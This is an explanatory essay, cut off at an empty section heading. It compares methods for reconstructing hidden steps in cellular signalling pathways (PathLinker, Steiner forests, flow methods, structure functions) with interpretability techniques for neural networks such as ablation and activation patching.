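# Reconstructing hidden intermediate steps in neural networks with the methods of signalling-pathway reconstruction

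## Unseen intermediate steps in cells and in neural networks

Pathway reconstruction is a group of methods in systems biology for working out how a signal travels through a cell. Biologists often know where the signal enters and which genes it affects. They have measured some of the proteins in between, and they infer the others from a map of known molecular interactions. A trained neural network poses a similar problem, because its inputs and outputs are visible but the steps between them are long lists of unlabelled numbers. A hidden intermediate is a step between input and output that no one has observed. It may be an unmeasured protein in a cell, or a concept that a network computes on the way to an answer but never writes out.

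Whether methods built for cells could recover hidden intermediate steps in neural networks depends on what an experimenter can see and change in each. A perturbation is a deliberate change to an input or a component, made to see what else changes. One objection to the comparison is that nobody can perturb a network's components separately. This objection is stronger under some meanings of "perturb separately" than under others.

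### How a signal crosses a cell

The RAS/MAPK pathway, which helps to control cell growth and division, is a typical case. The 2025 review *Targeting Kinase Suppressor of Ras 1 (KSR1) for Cancer Therapy* describes its first half. A signalling molecule outside the cell binds to a receptor, a protein that spans the cell membrane. Receptors then pair up and attach phosphate groups to each other's inner ends, which is called phosphorylation. The protein Grb2 docks at these phosphates and brings another protein, SOS, to the membrane. SOS switches on the protein RAS, which can then bind RAF. RAF is a kinase, an enzyme that phosphorylates other proteins, and its target is another kinase, MEK.

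According to *Targeting the MAPK Pathway in Cancer*, MEK then phosphorylates ERK, which moves into the nucleus and activates transcription factors such as ELK1, c-Fos and c-Myc. Transcription factors are proteins that bind DNA and turn genes up or down. The chain in order is receptor, Grb2, SOS, RAS, RAF, MEK, ERK, transcription factor.

Few experiments detect every step in a signalling pathway. They usually rely on a mass spectrometer, which identifies protein fragments by their mass. Koenig, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A phosphoproteome atlas of human cell lines*, identified about 30,000 phosphorylation sites in an average run, while the library they pooled from 33 cell lines held 225,832. Some of that gap reflects real differences between cell types, and some comes from missed detections. Many sites carry a phosphate in only a few copies of the protein, the phosphates come and go quickly,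 and the measurement of a site often depends on detecting a single fragment. *Protocol to study direct (de)phosphorylation events on a proteome-wide scale* warns that abundant fragments can also mask scarce ones, even when the instrument is sensitive enough to detect both. In *Selective knockout of PKA regulatory subunits reveal opposite catalytic and metabolic consequences*, a 2026 study of the kinase PKA, the instrument missed glycogen synthase, one of PKA's key targets during starvation, so the researchers had to infer that pathway from incomplete coverage.

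Even good measurements at both ends of a signalling pathway do not show the steps between them. In *Linking Proteomic and Transcriptional Data through the Interactome and Epigenome*, Huang, Clarke and colleagues (2013) studied brain tumour cells with a mutant growth-factor receptor. They had phosphorylation data on 88 proteins and a list of 1,623 genes whose activity differed, but neither dataset showed how the two were linked. They inferred which transcription factors were probably responsible for the gene changes, then searched for reliable interactions that would connect those factors to the phosphorylated proteins. The resulting network had 172 proteins, roughly a quarter of which were included only to complete a connection. When the team targeted highly connected proteins that the measurements alone had not identified, a large fraction of the drugs altered the cells' viability. This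 is fair evidence that the added proteins matter to the tumour cells, but weaker evidence that the algorithm put them in exactly the right places in the pathway.

Such searches take place in the interactome, the collection of all known molecular interactions. In *A Framework for Benchmarking Pathway Reconstruction Algorithms*, Talluri, Figueroa-Reid and colleagues (2026) start from a human interactome with 738,805 edges and keep the 210,667 that reach medium confidence. An edge is evidence that two proteins come into physical proximity. It has no direction, so it does not show which protein acts on which. It also does not establish that the interaction takes place in the cells under study, because an interaction may be active in healthy tissue and absent in diseased tissue.

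A reconstruction algorithm takes the interactome and some proteins of interest, and selects a small set of nodes and edges that connects those proteins, for example by ranking the paths between them. In *Pathways on demand*, Ritz, Poirel and colleagues (2016) set the task of recovering a pathway given only its receptors and transcriptional regulators. The result is a hypothesis, and nobody can simply look up whether it is right because, as Talluri and colleagues note, biological pathways lack a perfect gold standard.

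### A network small enough to work by hand

A neural network is a set of simple arithmetic units arranged in layers. The example here has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are each 0 or 1. It computes "exclusive or" (XOR): the output is 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. Between input and output is one hidden layer with three units, a, b and c. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers called weights, adds up the results with a constant, and replaces any negative total with zero:

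a = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

b = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

c = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

output = a + b + 0·c

| x₁ | x₂ | a | b | c | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A unit's activation is its value on a given input. The computation graph is the full wiring, with units as nodes and the flow of values as edges. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. Unit a represents "only the first input is on", and unit c represents "both inputs are on". The sum a + b represents "exactly one input is on", so this feature is a direction across two units, and no single hidden unit represents it. Large networks often represent features this way, and they may store more features than they have units, so that the directions overlap (superposition).

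A circuit is a part of the computation graph said to carry out a given behaviour. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, require it to contain at least one path from inputs to outputs. For them, an explanation consists of a circuit and a mapping from activations to features. In the example, the circuit for XOR consists of the inputs, a, b and the output. It excludes unit c, whose outgoing weight is zero. The mapping includes statements such as "a = 1 means that only the first input is on".

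A person chose the weights in this example. In practice, training adjusts the weights little by little until the outputs are good, and nobody decides what each unit will represent.

### Outputs, activations and interventions

Suppose first that an experimenter sees only outputs. A second network, with two hidden units, computes p = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and q = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), and its output is p − 2q. It gives the same outputs as the first network for all four combinations of zeros and ones. In the second network, the feature "both inputs are on", which is q, cancels the output when both inputs are 1, while the same feature has no effect on the output of the first network. Tests with only zeros and ones cannot show which network the experimenter has. The answer lacks identifiability, the property that the available data and assumptions fit only one answer. An experimenter who may choose other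 inputs can tell the two apart, because with both inputs at one half, the first network returns 0 and the second returns 1.

Readable activations help, but they can mislead. In the first network, c comes on in exactly the case where two active inputs produce no output, so someone recording the network may wrongly conclude that c switches the output off. The same mistake is possible in neuroscience. If one brain cell tends to fire just before another, it may be driving the other, or both may be receiving the same input. The 2012 article *When Two Become One* uses this example to argue that a causal connection can typically be identified only by intervening, in this case by forcing one cell to fire. In the small network, checking the zero weight would be enough to correct the mistake. A single weight in a large network reveals much less about a unit's effect, because many routes lead from the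 unit to the output.

An experimenter with access to a network's internals can change an activation and observe the output. Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to an average value. When both inputs are 1, setting c to zero leaves the first network's output at 0, so c contributed nothing to the output on that input. Setting q to zero in the second network on the same input raises the output from 0 to 2. Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from another input. When both inputs to the first network are 1, giving a the value it had on the input (1, 0) changes the output from 0 to 1.

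A researcher with a copy of a network has all of this at once. Chris Olah's essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists the advantages over studying brains: researchers can get every neuron's responses to any number of stimuli, without recording noise; they can see every connection and its weight; they can ablate parts easily; and different laboratories can study the identical network. Most of these are advantages over studying cells too. However, a user who reaches a commercial model through a chat window can observe only its outputs.

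| | Cell | Network open to inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Components | Proteins and their phosphorylation sites | Units, and features that may stretch across many units |
| Wiring | Partly unknown, and often without directions | Every weight known, with values flowing from input to output |
| Measurements | Some of the proteins in each run, with noise and gaps | Every activation on any chosen input |
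| Perturbations | Drugs and gene silencing, often partial, sometimes with effects on other proteins | Any activation or weight, set to any value and then restored |

Biologists therefore still have to find part of the wiring, while network researchers have all of it and need to learn which parts matter for a behaviour and what they represent. Anthropic's 2023 *Decomposing language models into understandable components* states that the mathematics of a trained network is known exactly, but not why the network produces the behaviour it does. The filtered interactome's 210,667 edges are about a thousandth of the pairs that some 20,000 human proteins could form, so the map excludes most candidate paths before the search begins. Complete wiring doesn't narrow the search in this way where every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next, because every candidate path exists.

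No published work appears to apply the full method of receptor-to-transcription-factor reconstruction to a trained network. The closest is *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), which traces links between features inside networks trained on single-cell data and compares them with known biology. More than half of the links joined features with shared biological annotations. One ran from a feature for the response to DNA damage, in layer 5, to a feature for the step into cell division, in layer 17. The links form biological cascades because the networks were trained on biological data. The tracing starts inside the network and does not search an interactome for unmeasured steps.

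### What "separately perturbable" can mean

In the weakest sense, a component is separately perturbable if an experimenter can perturb it alone. This is easy to do with units in a neural network. The makers of the *Neuron Persona Library*, a website from October 2026, pushed each of 442,368 neurons (the units in one type of layer) in the open language model Qwen3-8B alone, first up and then down, and asked the model "Who are you?" In about 4 percent of the replies, the model described itself as someone or something other than an AI. With one neuron in layer 7 pushed up, it described itself as a smallpox virus. Cell biologists can often perturb a single protein too. Ritz and colleagues, for instance, used short pieces of RNA to reduce how much of a single protein the cell makes.

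In a stricter sense, a perturbation is selective if it acts directly on one component and reaches the others only through it. The entry *Causation and Manipulability* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such a change "surgical". It also gives an example that isn't surgical, in which an experimenter gives patients a useless drug and they recover because taking it has a placebo effect. A kinase inhibitor that also blocks a second kinase fails for the same reason, since it can affect the outcome without acting through its intended target. *The Network Theory of Psychiatric Disorders* lists a further condition from the philosopher James Woodward, that the intervention should act as a switch for the component's other causes, turning off their influence on it. Overwriting an activation meets both conditions by construction, because the experimenter replaces one number and the rest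 of the arithmetic runs as before. Later units may change in response, and may even make up for the loss (self-repair), but only because that number changed.

Features are harder to isolate than units. In the small network, changing a while holding b fixed also changes a + b, so the features "only the first input is on" and "exactly one input is on" change together. Overlapping directions in a large network cause a bigger version of this problem.

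In the most demanding sense, the component must be a functional unit, a part with its own job in the computation. Even perfect access to a system does not guarantee that a component meets this standard. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, simulated an early computer chip with 3,510 transistors and completely known wiring, and removed transistors one at a time to see whether three video games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some transistors were necessary for only one game, but none was a "Donkey Kong transistor" with a job specific to that game. The transistors implement simple functions such as addition, and the job that an engineer would name belongs to a group of them.

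Researchers disagree about whether the neurons of language models are more like transistors or more like adders. The field had largely turned from neurons to learned features, which researchers extract by training a second network on the activations. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons give as sparse a description as these features. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further and argues that a network's own mechanisms are its legible building blocks. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron adds to the output and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Whether a neuron does one job or two can depend on how a job is defined. In one of their examples, a single neuron promotes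 the word "John" both for a password-cracking tool and for the writer of the fourth Gospel, which is one job if defined by the output and two if defined by the facts involved.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token (a word or piece of a word) to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, while the number needed rose about twentyfold. An explanation in terms of neurons can therefore grow longer as models grow, even if each neuron is easy to read. This result is compatible with the finding that most neurons have one job.

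## Finding unmeasured proteins in the Wnt signalling pathway

The 19 known Wnt proteins carry signals between cells, for instance during embryonic development and wound healing. In a cell that receives no Wnt signal, a group of proteins called the destruction complex keeps the level of the protein β-catenin low. When a Wnt binds to receptors on the cell surface, less of the destruction complex forms. β-catenin then builds up and moves into the nucleus, where it and transcription factors of the TCF/LEF family activate genes.

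Biologists know many of the proteins between the two ends of the Wnt pathway. NetPath, a hand-curated pathway database, lists 106 proteins and 428 interactions for Wnt signalling (Köse, Li and Ritz, 2023, *Growing Directed Acyclic Graphs*). The list is incomplete, and the pathway differs in other databases. Ritz and colleagues developed PathLinker, an algorithm that tries to rebuild such a pathway from its two ends, and used it to look for Wnt proteins missing from the databases.

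### How PathLinker ranks paths

PathLinker needs the pathway's receptors, its transcriptional regulators (transcription factors and other proteins that control genes) and an interactome. The interactome in the 2016 study had 12,046 proteins and 152,094 directed edges. Each edge has a weight w between 0 and 1, which estimates from the available evidence how probable the interaction is. The score of a path is the product of its weights:

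score = w₁ × w₂ × … × wₙ

Standard shortest-path algorithms add edge lengths rather than multiply weights, so PathLinker gives each edge of weight w the length −log w. Minimising the sum of these lengths maximises the product of the weights, so the shortest path has the highest score. To handle several receptors and regulators at once, PathLinker adds an artificial start node with a zero-length edge to every receptor, and an artificial end node with a zero-length edge from every regulator. It then finds the k shortest paths from start to end that visit no protein twice, where the user chooses k. The reconstruction is the union of these paths. Each protein and edge takes its rank from the first path in which it appears.

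Here is an example with a receptor R, a regulator T and four other proteins, A to D. The map has eight edges:

R→A 0.9, A→B 0.9, B→T 0.9, R→B 0.6, A→T 0.5, R→C 0.5, C→T 0.4, B→D 0.95

Only four paths lead from R to T. The costs below use natural logarithms.

| Rank | Path | Score | Cost | New in the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R→A→B→T | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73 | 0.32 | all four proteins and three edges |
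| 2 | R→B→T | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 | 0.62 | edge R→B |
| 3 | R→A→T | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.80 | edge A→T |
| 4 | R→C→T | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 1.61 | protein C and its two edges |

The longest path ranks first because all of its edges are reliable. With k = 1, PathLinker returns A and B as candidate hidden intermediates, and it adds C only at k = 4. Protein D never appears because no path from R to T runs through it, even though its edge has the highest weight on the map.

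If the weights are independent probabilities, a path's score is the probability that all its interactions exist, which is different from the probability that the signal takes that path. A cell could have every interaction in the first row and still send most of its signal through C.

### Precision and recall on curated pathways

Ritz and colleagues tested PathLinker on 15 pathways from NetPath, a curated database, computing 20,000 paths for each. They measured precision (the share of returned interactions that belong to the curated pathway) and recall (the share of the curated pathway's interactions that the algorithm returned). PathLinker's mean precision was 0.42 at a recall of 0.3, and 0.28 at a recall of 0.6. Results were similar on 32 pathways from KEGG, another curated database.

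Most of the rival methods look for one compact network, and five of them, including the prize-collecting Steiner forest and ResponseNet, recovered less than a tenth of the known interactions. Ritz, Poirel and colleagues later reported in *Corrigendum* (2016) that they had used the wrong input files for the Steiner forest, and they replaced the plot. A commercial program, Ingenuity Pathway Analyzer, recovered more, but its precision never exceeded 0.2.

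The closest competitor was the random walk with restarts, which follows a walker that moves at random between proteins, keeps jumping back to the input proteins, and favours the places it visits most. Its precision was better than PathLinker's at recalls between 0.05 and 0.13 and about the same elsewhere. However, it often failed to reach the regulators at the far end of the pathway. Within the first 1,000 ranked interactions, PathLinker found 90 percent of the regulators and the random walk found 38 percent. This matters more than a small difference in precision when looking for intermediates, because a reconstruction that doesn't connect the two ends explains little about how the signal gets across.

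The precision figures are too high. An interactome contains far more wrong answers than right ones for any single pathway, so the team counted only a sample of the wrong ones. Köse and colleagues, who include one of PathLinker's developers, write that sampling 50 wrong interactions for each right one inflates precision. In their own test they used all the wrong answers and a larger interactome of 577,617 edges. NetPath contained 22 percent of PathLinker's first 50 interactions for the Wnt pathway, against well under 1 percent of interactions picked at random. It contained 64 percent of PathLinker's first 50 proteins. Finding the members of a pathway is thus much easier than finding how they connect, and Ritz and colleagues saw the same difference with every algorithm they tried.

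PathLinker did well in two further checks. The interactome included NetPath's own interactions, which might have made the test circular, but performance was comparable when the team removed the interactions that only NetPath supported. The team also deleted 30 percent of the receptors and 30 percent of the regulators from the input. Precision fell only from 0.42 to 0.38 at a recall of 0.3, and from 0.28 to 0.22 at a recall of 0.6.

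An interaction that counts as an error in such a test may be a real one that the curators missed, but only an experiment can show whether it is. In Virginia Tech's *Computer scientists present new method to reconstruct signaling pathways*, Ritz calls such apparent errors an exciting and desirable outcome, because a laboratory can use the "mistakes" to decide what to test next. However, Rubel and Ritz point out in *Augmenting Signaling Pathway Reconstructions* that existing methods miss many known interactions, which limits confidence in the new ones they propose.

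### The laboratory test of CFTR

The first 200 paths for the Wnt pathway contained 16 proteins that neither NetPath nor KEGG assigned to it. Fifteen had some known connection to the pathway, though for several this was only a general role in modifying other proteins. The remaining protein was CFTR, a chloride channel in the cell membrane. Mutations in CFTR cause cystic fibrosis, but nobody had suggested a role for it in the Wnt pathway. It first appeared in the 59th path, between the receptor Ryk and Dab2, a protein already known to restrain β-catenin signalling.

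The team tested this prediction in HEK293 cells, a common human cell line. They gave the cells a gene for luciferase, an enzyme that produces light. TCF/LEF transcription factors controlled this gene, so more Wnt signalling meant more light. The team then made the cells produce one of 11 Wnts. Four of these (Wnt 1, 2, 3 and 3a) increased the light at least thirtyfold, and the other seven had weaker effects. They then silenced Ryk, CFTR or Dab2 with short pieces of RNA and measured both the light and the level of β-catenin.

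Silencing Ryk reduced signalling, but only in response to the four strong Wnts. Silencing CFTR or Dab2 increased signalling in response to nearly all the Wnts. Silencing any one of the three didn't change the light output of cells without a Wnt. The team also used CFTR as bait to pull its binding partners out of unstimulated cells, and both Ryk and Dab2 came with it.

Ritz and colleagues explain these results with a model in which Dab2 helps to maintain the destruction complex. When one of the four strong Wnts arrives, Ryk and CFTR draw Dab2 to the membrane, less of the destruction complex forms, and the signal grows. The model accounts for the results for two of the three proteins. Signalling falls without Ryk because Dab2 stays with the destruction complex, and it rises without Dab2 because the complex is weaker.

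CFTR is harder to fit into the model. If CFTR helps Ryk draw Dab2 away, silencing CFTR should reduce signalling, but the experiment found an increase. The increase also occurred with Wnts for which silencing Ryk made no difference, so CFTR probably acts at least partly by a route that doesn't begin at Ryk. CFTR also bound Ryk and Dab2 more weakly when the cells produced the strong Wnts, which is when the three proteins should come together according to the model. The team suggests that the cell breaks down CFTR once a Wnt arrives.

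The experiment is therefore good evidence that CFTR influences Wnt signalling and binds both of its predicted neighbours, but much weaker evidence that the proteins act in the order Ryk, CFTR, Dab2. PathLinker could not have predicted whether silencing CFTR would raise or lower the signal, because its edges do not distinguish activation from inhibition. If Ryk acts only through CFTR, silencing Ryk in a cell that has already lost CFTR should not change the signal further. The reported experiments did not test this, because they silenced only one protein at a time. Studies of the MAPK cascade go further and infer the connections themselves from perturbations.

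### The prize-collecting Steiner forest

PathLinker makes no use of measurements between the two ends. Often there are some, because a mass spectrometer has detected changes in a few dozen or a few hundred proteins scattered across the cell. The prize-collecting Steiner forest is a method for connecting them. Tuncbag, Braunstein and colleagues (2012), in *Simultaneous Reconstruction of Multiple Signaling Pathways via the Prize-Collecting Steiner Forest Problem*, give each detected protein v a prize p(v), which is larger when the experiment changed the protein more. Undetected proteins have no prize. Each edge e has a cost c(e), again the negative logarithm of its probability. A tree is a connected network without loops, and a forest is a set of separate trees. The algorithm looks for the forest F that minimises

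f(F) = Σ β·p(v) + Σ c(e) + ω·κ

The first sum runs over the proteins left out of the forest, so omitting a protein adds its prize multiplied by β to the total. The second sum runs over the edges in the forest. The last term adds ω for each of the κ trees. Undetected proteins enter only if they connect detected ones through edges that add little to the total. These added proteins, called Steiner nodes, are the method's candidates for hidden intermediates.

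Suppose that an experiment detected four proteins in the six-protein map: R, T and D, with a prize of 1 each, and C, with a prize of 0.3. Let β = 1 and ω = 0.5. The best forest is a single tree with the edges R→A, A→B, B→T and B→D, and its Steiner nodes are A and B. The edges cost 0.37, omitting C costs 0.3 and the tree costs 0.5, for a total of 1.17. Adding C would save its prize of 0.3, but its lowest-cost edge costs 0.69. The forest includes D because the experiment detected it, whereas PathLinker could never reach D.

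If ω drops to 0.1 while the data and the map stay the same, the best answer becomes four trees of one protein each, with a total objective value of 0.4 and no hidden intermediates. Tuncbag and colleagues describe the same effect at full scale, where a very small ω produces many tiny trees and a very large one produces a single big tree.

They tested the method on yeast's well-understood response to a mating pheromone. The map had 5,957 nodes and 35,998 edges. They assigned prizes to 106 proteins whose phosphorylation had changed and 118 genes whose activity had changed. To set β and ω, they computed 400 solutions and looked for a region where the number of trees was close to their average size. This rule is convenient but has no particular basis in biology.

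The chosen solution had six trees with more than ten nodes each, and different trees tended to contain different biological processes. It separated two related kinase cascades, one that prepares the cell for mating and one that maintains the cell wall. It also included SLT2, a kinase that controls the building of new cell wall and that was missing from the phosphorylation data. The algorithm found SLT2 through several transcription factors that SLT2 activates. It did not find the proteins above SLT2 in the cascade, which were further from the data, because the measurements gave too little support for including the edges that led to them.

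A second test used phosphorylation data comparing brain tumour cells with active and inactive forms of the receptor EGFR. The map included 331 receptors, and each tree had to start at one of them. The algorithm had no information about how the cells differed, but it placed EGFR at the root of the largest tree. The team then deleted EGFR and a close relative from the map and ran the search again. Of the 42 proteins that had been downstream of EGFR, the algorithm placed 37 under other receptors. Tuncbag and colleagues use such deletions to find receptors whose role EGFR may have masked. The result also means that the measurements fit several receptors almost equally well.

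### ResponseNet and minimum-cost flow

Yeger-Lotem, Riva and colleagues developed ResponseNet in *Bridging high-throughput genetic and transcriptional data reveals cellular responses to alpha-synuclein toxicity* to connect two kinds of experiment that rarely identify the same genes. Genetic screens tend to find the regulators of a response, whereas measurements of gene activity often detect its metabolic consequences. ResponseNet models the signal as a flow that starts at the hits from the genetic screen, passes through known interactions and ends at the genes whose activity changed. The hidden intermediates are the proteins that carry flow but were not hits in either experiment.

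If fᵢⱼ is the flow from protein i to protein j, the algorithm minimises

Σ −log(wᵢⱼ)·fᵢⱼ − γ·(total flow)

subject to two rules: whatever flows into an intermediate protein must flow out again, and no edge may carry more than its capacity. The first term makes unreliable edges expensive. The second rewards the algorithm for sending more flow, and a larger γ therefore gives a larger network. Because all of these expressions are linear, standard linear programming finds an optimal solution.

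On the six-protein map, suppose that one unit has to travel from R to T and that each edge can carry at most half a unit. The lowest-cost flow sends half through R→B→T and half through R→A→T, for a total cost of 0.71. It leaves out the edge A→B, which is part of PathLinker's top-ranked path, R→A→B→T. Sending half a unit along that path would use up both R→A and B→T, so the other half would have to go through C, and the total cost would be 0.96. PathLinker's path and the flow solution are both optimal, but they differ because PathLinker scores each path by itself, while a flow algorithm chooses all of its routes together.

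### What the map contributes

All three methods depend on an interactome that rules out most connections in advance. PathLinker's interactome contains 152,094 of about 145 million possible directed edges, a fraction of about 0.00105. If any protein could act on any other, about 145 million chains with exactly two intermediates would connect a given receptor to a given regulator. If the known edges were scattered at random, the expected number would be 145 million × 0.00105³, or about 0.17. Real edges cluster around a few highly connected proteins, so some pairs have many chains and others have none, but the reduction is still very large.

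The CFTR prediction shows how much PathLinker can depend on interactions already in the map. An earlier study of the proteins that bind CFTR had found the edge between Ryk and CFTR while investigating something else, and other researchers had studied how Dab2 affects the recycling of CFTR. PathLinker linked these known interactions into a likely route between the ends of the Wnt pathway. Without the earlier study, it could not have produced that path at any setting of k.

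Tuncbag and colleagues tested whether the map's edges matter by shuffling them at random ten times, while keeping the tumour data and all the settings the same. The resulting trees were thin chains of at most nine proteins and contained none of the original receptors. A second kind of shuffle, which kept the pattern of connections but moved the proteins around within it, gave similar trees.

Other methods do less well on this kind of control. Talluri and colleagues cite a comparison of eight algorithms that look for disease-related clusters in an interactome. For most of them, results on the real map were no more biologically meaningful than results on random maps in which each protein kept its number of partners. These algorithms mainly picked out well-connected proteins. Some proteins have many recorded partners partly because many laboratories have studied them, so an algorithm that favours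 them may rediscover what biologists have been interested in. *Network-Based Interpretation of Diverse High-Throughput Datasets through the Omics Integrator Software Package* gives an example with the Steiner forest, which joined input from three unrelated pathways into one tree until the researchers added a penalty for highly connected proteins.

The choice of interactome, the map of protein interactions, can matter more than the choice of algorithm. Talluri and colleagues describe an earlier benchmark of three reconstruction methods on the cell's response to epidermal growth factor. In that benchmark, the interactome influenced the recovered interactions more than either the method or the experimental context did.

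The map limits which paths are possible, while measuring an intermediate protein can give a reason to prefer one possible path over another. In the small example, detecting C strongly enough would bring it into the Steiner forest despite its unreliable edges, but PathLinker would still rank it last.

### Different pathways from the same data

Köse and colleagues compared PathLinker's reconstruction of the Wnt pathway with those from two versions of a newer algorithm, which grows a network one path at a time and allows no feedback loops. All three started from the same receptors, regulators and interactome, and each stopped when it had as many proteins as the NetPath version. Only 17 percent of the predicted proteins appeared in all three. But the proteins unique to each reconstruction included more members of another database's Wnt pathway than expected by chance, so the algorithms seem to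 have found different parts of the same system.

A single algorithm's results can vary just as much with its parameter settings. Magnano and Gitter (2021), in *Automating parameter selection to avoid implausible biological pathway models*, ran the Steiner forest with 1,000 parameter settings on 1,257 human proteins that affect influenza infection. They ranked the resulting networks by how closely their structure resembled curated pathways. The 50 top-ranked settings together gave a network of 86 proteins, while the 50 in the middle of the ranking gave a network of 7,337. They also ran four algorithms on 15 NetPath pathways and recorded the best agreement that any setting achieved, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The best agreement exceeded 0.3 for only 4 of the 60 pairs of algorithm and pathway, and never exceeded 0.4.

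In August 2026, Talluri and colleagues announced a benchmark for comparing pathway reconstruction algorithms. They warn that different algorithms can return "entirely different pathways" from the same dataset, and that researchers tend to choose an algorithm because it is familiar or popular. Their software, SPRAS, runs 14 algorithms in a common format, including PathLinker, ResponseNet and two implementations of the Steiner forest. They plan to apply these algorithms to 822 datasets, which could take up to 3.4 million runs. They will select parameters by the general shape of the networks the algorithms produce, to avoid tuning the algorithms to the answers.

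The paper is a registered report, which sets out the methods before the results are known. The schedule allows about eight months from approval to the final manuscript, and no results appear to have been published as of early December 2026. In a pilot study of seven algorithms on five curated pathways, no algorithm performed best on all the datasets.

Even the full benchmark will not have a perfect gold standard. For 627 of the datasets, which come from cancer cell lines, it compares the reconstructed proteins with the genes that each cell line needs to survive. But the proteins that carry a signal only partly overlap with those essential for survival. For another 124 datasets, the benchmark uses lists of genes associated with a disease, and for one it uses proteins from published versions of the EGFR pathway. Only the 70 datasets built from curated pathways include known edges. For the other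 752, the benchmark can check which proteins an algorithm selects but not how it connects them.

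## The MAPK cascade: inferring connections by disturbing one part at a time

PathLinker and the other search methods take their connections from a map of known interactions. Biologists can also infer connections without a map, by perturbing a pathway's proteins one at a time and measuring how all of them respond. The MAPK cascade, in which RAF activates MEK and MEK activates ERK, is a common test case because it is short and well studied. Even there, the raw responses are hard to interpret because reducing RAF also changes MEK and ERK, and if ERK feeds back on RAF, every perturbation eventually changes all three proteins. Researchers have to calculate the connections from the responses, and the calculation has a unique answer only under certain conditions.

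### Two wirings behind the same data

Gonçalves and Warnick (2006), in *Dynamical Structure Functions for the Estimation of LTI Networks with Limited Information*, worked out these conditions for linear systems with some unmeasured parts. In a linear system, each quantity's rate of change is a weighted sum of the quantities and inputs acting on it. Cells are not linear, but a linear system often approximates them well for small changes around a steady state.

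One of their examples has a single input u and two measured quantities, x₁ and x₂. A prime marks a rate of change. In the first possible wiring, a chain, the input acts on x₁ and x₁ acts on x₂:

x₁′ = u − x₁

x₂′ = x₁ − 2x₂

The alternative is a parallel wiring with an unmeasured quantity, x₃. The input acts on x₁ and x₃ separately, and only x₃ acts on x₂:

x₁′ = u − x₁

x₃′ = u − x₃

x₂′ = x₃ − 2x₂

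If everything starts at zero, x₃ always equals x₁, because the two obey the same equation. An experimenter who sees only u, x₁ and x₂ therefore can't tell whether x₁ or its hidden twin is driving x₂. Both wirings have the same transfer function, the formula that gives a linear system's response to any input:

G(s) = [1/(s+1), 1/((s+1)(s+2))]

The first entry describes how x₁ responds, and the second describes how x₂ responds. The variable s reflects how fast the signals change. At s = 0, the entries give the final levels under a constant input of 1, with x₁ at 1 and x₂ at ½. Each factor in a denominator corresponds to a stage at which the signal lags.

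The transfer function already contains everything we can learn about x₁ and x₂ from this input, so longer or more precise recordings would not help. A new input that acts on x₁ alone would distinguish the chain from the parallel wiring. If it raises x₁, x₂ also rises in the chain but does not change in the parallel wiring.

### How many inputs are enough

The general result follows from counting unknowns. Suppose that there are p measured quantities and m inputs. The wiring consists of two tables. The table Q contains the effect of each measured quantity on each of the others, which makes p² − p entries. The table P contains the effect of each input on each measured quantity, which makes pm entries. An effect counts as direct if it doesn't pass through another measured quantity, though it may pass through unmeasured ones. The two tables are related to the transfer function by

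(I − Q)G = P

where I is the identity matrix. This amounts to pm equations for p² − p + pm unknowns, so the experimenter is always p² − p equations short. In the example above there are four unknowns and two equations. For three proteins and three inputs there are 15 unknowns and nine equations.

Setting Q to zero and P equal to G is always a solution. The measured quantities then have no effect on one another, and the inputs alone produce every response. Yuan, Stan and colleagues (2012) point out in *Minimal realization of the dynamical structure function* that without suitable experiments, any internal wiring fits the data equally well, from no connections to every possible connection.

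Gonçalves and Warnick proved what is needed to remove this freedom. If there are as many inputs as measured states, and nothing is known beforehand about the wiring between those states, the wiring can be recovered if and only if each input controls one measured state independently. "Independently" means that an input reaches its own measured state before it affects any other. P then has only p unknown entries, one for each input, and the total falls to p², which is the number of equations. With H as the inverse of G, the solution is

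Qᵢⱼ = −Hᵢⱼ/Hᵢᵢ

Prior knowledge can replace some of this control. Each connection the experimenter knows to be absent removes one unknown, and an input can then be allowed to act on more than one measured state.

The theorem recovers the connections between measured states and absorbs any hidden intermediates into them. If protein 1 acts on protein 2 through an unmeasured protein, the result is a single link from 1 to 2. In Yuan and colleagues' five-part example, one link passes through a hidden state and therefore has two lagging stages, where a direct link would have one. Their algorithm uses the stages in all the links together to calculate the smallest number of hidden states that could produce the observed behaviour. There may be more hidden states than this, and the algorithm cannot determine how they are connected to each other.

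Ignoring hidden states can produce false connections. In another example from Gonçalves and Warnick, x₁ and a hidden x₃ act on each other and oscillate, and x₃ drives x₂. A linear system of two quantities can oscillate only if each affects the other. An analyst who assumes that x₁ and x₂ are the whole system will therefore infer a nonexistent link from x₂ back to x₁.

An experimenter who measures only the levels at which a system settles can also make the opposite mistake and miss a real connection. Suppose x₁ and x₂ activate each other, and both also activate a hidden x₃, which inhibits them. With the strengths Gonçalves and Warnick chose, the direct activation and the inhibition through x₃ cancel exactly in the final levels, so x₁ and x₂ appear unconnected. Measuring the levels over time would reveal the connection, because the direct effect arrives before the effect through x₃.

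### Modular response analysis

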